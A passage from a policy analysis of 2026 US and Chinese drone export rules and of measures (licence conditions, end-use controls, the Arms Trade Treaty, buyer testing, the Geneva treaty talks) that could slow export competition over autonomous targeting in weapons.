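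*BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (Fox, 2026) goes through the August rule entry by entry. The new tests are endurance, range, sensors, military design and the identity of the user, and none of the changes concerns swarming or autonomous targeting. The relaxed software controls could still matter for autonomy, because a company that writes navigation or recognition software for a two-hour civilian drone can presumably now sell it to more countries without a licence, and a foreign buyer might later adapt it for a weapon. The end-use rules still apply if the customer is an army in China.

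### Foreign availability as a reason to relax

The bureau justified the January change partly by "broad foreign availability", meaning buyers could already get similar drones from other countries. In August it argued that the knowledge behind drones with more than an hour's endurance had spread worldwide, taught openly in universities and shared by open-source communities, according to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026). The bureau concluded that the old controls no longer worked and disproportionately burdened American companies.

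This argument uses supplier substitution as a reason for policy. It is more convincing for civilian drones than it was for the Reaper, because many companies sell hobbyists and farmers drones that can fly for 40 minutes. The point about universities doesn't depend on rival sellers, because a control on freely available knowledge would achieve little even if only one country made drones.

Competition was nevertheless part of the reasoning. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026) explains that licensing requirements might have encouraged foreign partners to buy from America's competitors. The January rule describes a strong drone industry as vital to the companies that supply the US armed forces. On the day the August rule took effect, President Trump announced tariffs of up to 100 per cent on imported drones and components. Removing obsolete paperwork would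 not have required tariffs, so Washington was also trying to help American companies at home and abroad.

### Beijing tightens, then does some of each

China had meanwhile been restricting drone exports to the United States. In June 2026 it added ten American organisations, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal, to its export control list (Thomson Reuters, *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list*, 2026). On 5 August it extended the restrictions from individual organisations to the whole United States. Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026) reports that officials would review every export of listed drones, key components and related technology to the United States case by case, and that exporters could not use simplified procedures.

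The ministry cited national security and non-proliferation, but the timing suggests retaliation. AFP's *China tightens export controls on dual-use drones* (2026) describes the August tightening as a response to American trade sanctions over forced labour and national security. A bulletin from Shenzhen's Commerce Development Promotion Centre (2026) groups it with other Chinese countermeasures and with Washington's listing of 43 Chinese companies under a law on Xinjiang. The tightening can't have been a response to the American drone tariffs, which came eight days later.

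The October rules apply to exports generally and took effect on 18 November. They require licences for autopilots, drones that can fly out of the operator's sight for three hours or more, drone engines with more than 16 kilowatts of continuous power, and turbojets with at least 400 newtons of thrust. They also cover some large electric motors and propeller blades, so a foreign manufacturer that builds its own airframe may still need a Chinese licence for the parts.

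For drones that can handle strong gusts and fly for 30 minutes to three hours, exporters can register the details before each shipment and receive a certificate. Companies with good compliance systems and regular customers may qualify for general licences. Neither shortcut is available for exports to the United States unless China has lifted its August restrictions.

AFP presented these rules as a tightening, while *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, described tighter controls on riskier items and easier procedures for common ones. The text of the rules supports Chen's reading better, though a state newspaper has reason to stress the benefits for trade. In answers published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that some once-advanced drones had become consumer products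 and that the changes reflected what industry had reported. China had also given advance notice of the rules to governments with which it holds export-control talks.

### Were the two governments racing to relax?

China set a three-hour threshold two months after the United States set the same one. This is roughly what we would see if governments were competing to loosen controls, with one relaxing its rules and the other following so that its own companies don't lose orders. China has sales to protect. AFP reports that China's DJI has captured more than two-thirds of the global drone market in recent years.

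Both governments had a simple reason to raise the old limit, since ordinary commercial drones had come to exceed it. This fits the rest of China's list better than the explanation that China was mainly trying to match the American rule. A government with that aim would probably have dropped the gust test and stopped controlling drones with less than three hours' endurance altogether. China kept the test, still requires registration, and restricts engines, autopilots and swarm-control technology that its companies could otherwise sell more freely.

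China's August restriction was mostly trade retaliation, since it singled out one country during a dispute. Its October rules seem mainly intended to update its controls, with some help for exporters. The American changes were meant both to update controls and to win sales, and officials openly gave both reasons. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered, because "foreign availability" can mean either that a control has stopped working or that a competitor is getting the business.

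This is weaker evidence of competition between governments than Washington's decisions on the Reaper, when an official named Turkey and China as the rivals to beat. It is even weaker evidence about autonomy, because neither country's drone entries had contained a limit on autonomous targeting in civilian drones that its government could relax.

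## Which measures could slow the pressure

A government that wants to slow the spread of autonomous targeting needs to adopt a new rule or apply an existing one in a new way. It can judge each option by asking which mechanism behind export rivalry the measure would weaken, which sellers it would bind, whether anyone could check compliance, and what happened when governments tried something similar.

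### Restraining one seller or all of them

In the two-seller example, suppose a seller with autonomous targeting beats one without it 80 per cent of the time. Both sellers then pay 10 to add it, and each expects to earn 40. Now suppose one seller's government requires a long licence review for every weapon that can attack without approval, which raises that seller's cost of adding autonomy from 10 to 35. The seller would expect to earn 15 with autonomy (half of 100, minus 35) and 20 without it, so it leaves autonomy out. Its expected profit falls from 40 to 20, and its rival, which still offers autonomy, wins 80 per cent of the time.

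If both governments impose the burden, neither seller adds autonomy, and each expects to earn more than it did without any rule. A buyer can produce the same result alone. If its tender rules cut the autonomous seller's chance of winning from 80 to 55 per cent, adding autonomy no longer repays its cost of 10, wherever the seller is based.

| Situation | First seller expects | Second seller expects | Chance the buyer gets autonomy |
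|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No rule | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Licence burden on the first seller only | 20 | 70 | 80% |
| Licence burden on both | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| Buyer's rule lowers p to 0.55 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

Most real agreements would bind some exporters and miss others. Suppose five sellers compete and the buyer is, as before, four times as likely to choose a given autonomous offer as a given offer without autonomy. If licence burdens keep four of the sellers from offering autonomy, the fifth wins half the time, so the buyer gets autonomy in half of the contests instead of all of them. An incomplete rule can therefore do some good, but not if the buyer insists on autonomy, because the fifth seller then always wins.

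The burden also has to be large enough. If a company's own army has already paid for the software, the company doesn't have to recover the original 10, and the extra 25 will not deter it. Even if both sellers face that burden, each does better by offering autonomy, getting 25 instead of 20 if the rival also offers it and 55 instead of 50 if the rival doesn't. Large domestic programmes such as the Pentagon's could therefore stop an otherwise effective export rule from working.

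### Licences that require an operator's approval

A government could allow a company to export a drone only in a version that requires an operator to approve each target. Governments have set broadly similar conditions before. Under the American policy of 2020, for example, a foreign buyer needed permission to arm a drone it had bought unarmed. There seems to be no public example of a licence that requires human confirmation, though such a condition could be confidential.

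The condition would act directly on supply push, because a company could no longer use autonomous targeting to win a foreign order. In a country like Israel, where companies generally need a licence to market a weapon as well as to ship it, officials could also stop a company from advertising autonomous targeting. A government could impose the condition without anyone else's consent, but the condition would bind only that government's own companies, and they could lose sales.

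After delivery, a buyer might find the setting that switches off the approval step, or the seller might send a software update that removes it. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) lists checks after shipment among the European Union's best practices, while Chile told the same group that its own controls of this kind were limited. Even a thorough count of the drones in a depot mainly shows whether the buyer still has them, not which software they run.

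Governments can make it harder to change a drone's software after export. They can require the exporting company to leave the autonomous code out of the export version and to build the drone so that it accepts only software the company has signed. They can also require a new licence for any update that removes the approval step. The company has a good reason to comply because it will need more licences later, so the government has more influence over it than over the buyer.

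These measures would not stop a buyer with capable engineers from adding autonomy after the sale. Manufacturers already fit purchased guidance modules to other companies' drones, and an army could do the same to an imported one. But the condition can still slow competition between exporters, because when a buyer adds autonomy itself, no seller has won the order by offering it.

### Controls on software, data and chips

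A licence condition on finished drones would not cover the trade in modules and models. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI suggests that governments state which uses of AI should trigger export controls, and gives integration into fully autonomous weapons as an example. Under such an end-use control, a company exporting a recognition model that is not on a control list would presumably still need a licence if it knew the customer meant to use the model in such a weapon. A drone maker that had fallen behind would then find it harder to buy a competitor's new feature. One software supplier may serve dozens of drone makers, so controlling a few suppliers could affect many products.

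End-use controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons rest on treaties that define what officials should prevent. Brockmann points out that no convention or clear norm does this for military AI. Officials could borrow the definition in the expert group's September 2026 report, but it depends on what a weapon can do. The software in Helsing's HX-2 might well meet it, even though a pilot confirms each target. A control based on capability could therefore cover much of the guidance now used under human supervision. A control based on the customer's intentions would be narrower, but officials would have to rely on the customer's promise.

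Officials would need special audits to check compliance, and Brockmann adds that some companies and researchers may not even realise that they are exporters.

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that controls on AI hardware and software can't work at all because the necessary engineers and open-source code have already spread around the world. The algorithms that guide warehouse robots and self-driving vehicles can also guide weapons, and the weapons don't need scarce chips. Shield AI lists a computer for its V-BAT drone's autonomy that performs 100 trillion operations a second. The American threshold for controlling exports of advanced chips was 4,800 trillion in 2023, or 48 times as much. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expected Chinese companies to make an equivalent of the V-BAT's computer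 soon.

A government could lower the threshold for controlling chips, but the controls would then cover the chips in a great many civilian robots. Russia's Lancet drone tracks targets with a Jetson module, one of a family of small computers from the American company Nvidia that have many ordinary uses. In a study of facial recognition, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI found that governments are often unwilling to restrict technology widely used in commercial products.

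Simmons-Edler and colleagues also worry about the harm to research. They object to visa bans on Chinese scientists, citing Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who led the development of China's rocket programme after the United States expelled him early in the Cold War.

Their argument is convincing for chips and basic algorithms, but less so for an end-use control, which would still let the same chip go freely to a warehouse. They also make an important exception for military data, which they expect to be the main limit on how well autonomous weapons work. They think protecting this data and the trained models is more feasible than restricting AI research. But Ukraine, which has a lot of this data, has already opened battlefield data for AI training.

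Limiting the effect of export rivalry is also easier than keeping autonomous weapons out of every army, because a measure only has to make autonomy less profitable in contested sales. But this gets harder if autonomy really is becoming cheap. If adding autonomy cost 2 instead of 10, both sellers in the example would add it for a buyer with only a slight preference for it (p above 0.52), and an extra licence burden of 25 would no longer stop them at p = 0.8.

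### Risk assessment under the Arms Trade Treaty

Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty already requires parties to assess the risks of individual exports, which could lead a government to refuse to export the autonomous version of a loitering munition. Beijer (2021), in *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty*, describes this assessment and the prohibitions in Article 6 as key elements of the treaty.

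It could also support a licence condition. Control Arms (2026), a campaign coalition, explains that a government must consider measures to reduce the risk before deciding whether the remaining risk is "overriding". A version that requires human confirmation might be one such measure. Under the European Union's own test, members refuse an export if there is a "clear risk". This test seems easier to apply because officials do not have to weigh the risk against the benefits of the sale.

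The Arms Trade Treaty's membership is a serious weakness. China joined in 2020, but the United States, Russia, Israel and Turkey are not parties, and their companies make many of the loitering munitions on the market. Control Arms reports that only 53 parties regulate parts and components, although Article 4 requires it, so many governments may not assess a guidance module sold separately. Uncrewed boats and submarines are outside the treaty's scope.

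Because of software updates, a government may learn of an autonomous mode only after it has approved the sale. Article 7(7) deals with reassessing a licence when new information appears, and Control Arms argues that open-ended licences are inconsistent with it. The coalition raised the issue in 2026, using arms transfers to Sudan as a case study, but the working group made no specific recommendation. Governments are apparently reluctant to revisit sales they have already approved.

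Outsiders can check little of this. By a meeting in March 2026, governments had submitted 68 per cent of the annual reports due for 2024, and they withhold 31 per cent of reports from the public. Even a complete public report of drone deliveries would probably not identify the software. The assessment also focuses on the recipient, so sellers could still compete on autonomy for any customer with a respectable record. It is better suited to keeping autonomous weapons from abusive armies than to slowing the development of those weapons.

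Companies could assess the risks themselves. Under United Nations principles on business and human rights, a valid export licence alone does not fulfil a company's duty to examine how customers may use its products. The treaty's parties disagree about how thoroughly new guidance should cover this. A careful company that turned down an order would still be in the same position as the first seller under a one-sided rule.

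### The armed-drone declaration of 2016

A common rule among exporters could spare companies this disadvantage. The closest attempt began on 5 October 2016, when the United States and 44 other countries published a joint declaration on the export and use of armed drones. *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade* (Jensen, 2016) describes it as a basis for talks on more detailed standards, which were to begin in early 2017.

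The text of the US-led drone export initiative placed few demands on countries. It affirmed that international law applies to armed drones and called for responsible exports and more transparency. According to UPI (2016), it also said that none of its principles should undermine a country's legitimate interest in making, exporting or buying these drones. Article 36's *Joint civil society statement on US-led drone export initiative* calls the principles weak and vague. Just Security reported that some commentators also thought the principles fell below existing American standards.

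Fifty-three states eventually endorsed the declaration, and a smaller group led by the United States worked on politically binding standards in 2017. In a joint statement published by Amnesty International, campaigners asked for clear commitments and a process for reviewing whether governments kept them. No such standards seem to have followed. By 2022, SIPRI found no dedicated multilateral process on armed drones, and there was still no binding instrument in 2026, according to SIPRI's latest yearbook chapter on the subject.

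It is unclear exactly why the work stopped. The United States had evidently changed its priorities by March 2018, when it asked other MTCR members to treat slower drones more leniently.

The declaration's membership would have been a problem anyway, because several drone producers did not sign. AIN's *U.S., Other Nations Sign Declaration on Armed Drone Exports* (2016) lists Israel, Russia, China and India among them, and The Express Tribune's *US, other countries issue declaration on export, use of armed drones* adds France and Brazil. Turkey is not among the first 44 partners listed on the legal site JD Supra. Turkey and China together made about nine in ten of the sales in CNAS's three-country count.

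Commentators had expected this. The defence news site Quwa observed that most buyers were fighting insurgencies and could not easily meet strict human rights standards, so China and Russia had little reason to join. An article in Lawfare predicted that the declaration would do little to slow the spread of armed drones but might hinder American exports. As in the bidding example, a seller that holds back alone loses orders, and the buyer usually gets the weapon anyway.

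A rule on autonomous targeting might start from a better position than the 2016 declaration did. Germany, Poland and Ukraine all joined that declaration, and their companies now make some of the best-documented guidance for small drones. Together with the United States, they could restrict more of this technology than the signatories could of the trade in large armed drones. It would also be easier to judge whether a country had kept a narrow commitment, such as exporting no weapon that attacks people or vehicles without an operator's approval, than whether it had kept a promise to export responsibly.

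Companies' support for such a rule would depend on their position in the market. Two equal sellers would each earn 50 with the rule instead of 40 without it. A company that expected to be the only one offering autonomy would expect to earn 70 without the rule and would lose 20 by accepting it. Its government would probably resist the rule or ask for a definition that exempted the company's product.

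The agreement would also need a way to stop members from accepting export orders that others had refused. EU governments consult one another about refused licences and record them in a confidential database, according to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation. The MTCR's comparable policy has a gap, because when a member leaves a request unanswered, there may be no formal refusal for the others to respect.

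### What buyers can require and test

If a buyer's tender accepts only weapons that require human confirmation, Turkish, Chinese and American bidders all have to comply, even if no exporter has joined an agreement. This weakens the premise that autonomy wins sales. In the two-seller example, it costs the sellers nothing because neither has to pay for autonomy.

The number of companies that qualified for the Pentagon's second Gauntlet suggests that companies respond to buyers' rules. That programme encouraged autonomy, but a defence ministry could use similar scoring to reward a clear picture for the operator or a reliable way to abort an attack. STM promised full operator control over its munitions for a European customer, which suggests that sellers will readily offer human control when they think the buyer wants it.

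A ministry could also test whether a drone attacks only approved targets before accepting delivery. For example, it could park two similar vehicles near each other, have the operator approve one, then cut the radio link and hide the approved vehicle behind a screen. If the drone attacks the other vehicle, it has selected a target without approval. The ministry could repeat the test after each software update. This is much easier than having a foreign licensing officer inspect the drones in a depot, because the buyer owns them and can choose the conditions.

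The main limitation is that each requirement covers only one contract. Suppose nine countries insist on confirmation and a tenth prefers autonomy at p = 0.8. Adding autonomy for the tenth contract raises a seller's expected income by 30 for a cost of 10, so autonomy is still worth developing. The nine countries get the weapons they asked for, but their neighbours can buy the autonomous version. An army that desperately needs more autonomy also won't write the requirement.

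Independent checks of sellers' claims could help buyers that have no strong view. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that "human in the loop" has become a nearly meaningless reassurance. They would require makers and governments to state clearly how autonomous a weapon is, using an international standard. They also want independent watchdogs and journalists to have access when armies use advanced autonomous weapons.

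The gap between Helsing's claims for the HX-2 and its reported results in Ukraine shows why outside evidence matters. A ministry that had seen only the company's figure might have paid too much for the guidance. If sellers' demonstrations overstate how well autonomy works, independent tests would lower p and so reduce the reward for adding the feature.

But the tests could raise p. If an independent laboratory found that a drone recognised camouflaged howitzers reliably without help, buyers who had doubted the technology might start asking for it. Testing therefore slows the pressure only where sellers are exaggerating. Armies will also keep some results secret, but the published scores from the first Gauntlet show that a buyer can release something useful without publishing everything, though those scores measured performance and not human control.

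### The treaty talks in Geneva

Unlike export rules, a treaty on autonomous weapons could cover weapons that countries make for their own forces, so it could apply to domestic orders and arms races as well as exports. It could also affect sellers in countries that didn't join, because buyers in the treaty would no longer want the prohibited weapons.

Support for negotiations grew in the years before the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries endorsed the expert group's draft text as a basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 did so a year later. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject on 29 October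 2026. A week earlier, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft in 2027.

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday the 21st. Any one of the 128 parties could block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording became weaker overnight. Delegates first discussed a "framework protocol", then a plain protocol, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of these words. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and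 restrictions were gone.

The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus. JURIST reports that the parties will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States had argued for voluntary norms, and Russia said that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

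Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concluded that governments serious about the matter would have to pursue it elsewhere. The group could still produce wording that others later use, but Russia and the United States can each block its adoption as a binding protocol under this convention. Companies can develop several generations of small drones before the group finishes its work.

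Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, after talks under the same convention produced weaker rules. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave because they feared a Russian attack. The mine ban shows that a treaty can bind many countries without the biggest military powers, but that members may leave when war seems close.

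A ban on autonomous drones would be harder to verify than a ban on mines, which inspectors can count and destroy. An autonomous drone may be physically identical to one that needs human approval to attack. Inspectors would have to examine the software and test whether the drone attacks without approval, and few armies would welcome that. The treaty would restrict exporters directly only if it also included a clause on transfers. The expert group's December 2025 draft had such a clause for weapons that nobody could use lawfully, but the new mandate does not guarantee that the clause will return.

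### What restraint would cost a defender

The strongest objection to an agreement among exporters is that it would do the most harm to defenders that depend on imports. An army with fewer soldiers than its enemy, like Ukraine's, has the most to gain from weapons that need few operators, and the agreement would not stop Russia from building such weapons for itself.

The rule's drawbacks depend on how much it covers. If it requires human confirmation but allows terminal guidance, Ukraine keeps its fibre-optic drones and the guidance that has reportedly raised its hit rates sharply. Autonomy is easier to justify in weapons that shoot down missiles and drones, so the rule could also exempt those weapons.

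Some useful weapons would remain off limits. An operator couldn't approve targets for a drone searching for vehicles in an area with no working link, and one operator couldn't properly check the targets of thirty drones at once. If recognition software becomes reliable enough, refusing such weapons to an outnumbered army could lead to the deaths of many of its soldiers. Supporters of restraint have to accept that risk or make exceptions.

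An exception for countries under attack would make export restrictions less harmful, but it would also let sellers test autonomous targeting in combat and advertise the results. Governments could try to prevent this by licensing the autonomous version only for the defender and barring companies from marketing it elsewhere. They would have to keep that ban in place after the war, when the companies would have factories running at full capacity and a combat record that could persuade buyers.

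The table compares the measures on the four questions.

| Measure | What it weakens | Which sellers it binds | Can anyone check? | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence condition requiring human confirmation | Reward for adding autonomy to exports | Those in one country | Partly, through the company; hard once the buyer has the drone | American conditions on arming and use |
| End-use control on autonomous weapons | Trade in software and modules | Those in countries that adopt it | With difficulty, through audits and digital forensics | Controls for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons |
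| Arms Trade Treaty risk assessment | Sales to high-risk buyers | Those in member states, which do not include the US, Russia, Israel or Turkey | Poorly; many reports are secret or missing | Existing assessments, with little review after approval |
| Common rule among exporters | Fear of losing orders to a rival | Those in participating countries | Partly, if governments share refusals | 2016 declaration, which stalled without key sellers |
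| Buyers' requirements and tests | Advantage of autonomy in a tender | Every bidder for that contract | Yes, by the buyer | Pentagon Gauntlets, which rewarded autonomy |
| Independent checks of claims | Exaggerated advertising | Those that submit products | Yes, but some results stay secret | Published Gauntlet scores |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Export rivalry, home demand and arms races | Those in member states, and others indirectly through buyers | With difficulty, because software decides | Mine ban; Geneva talks without a treaty mandate |
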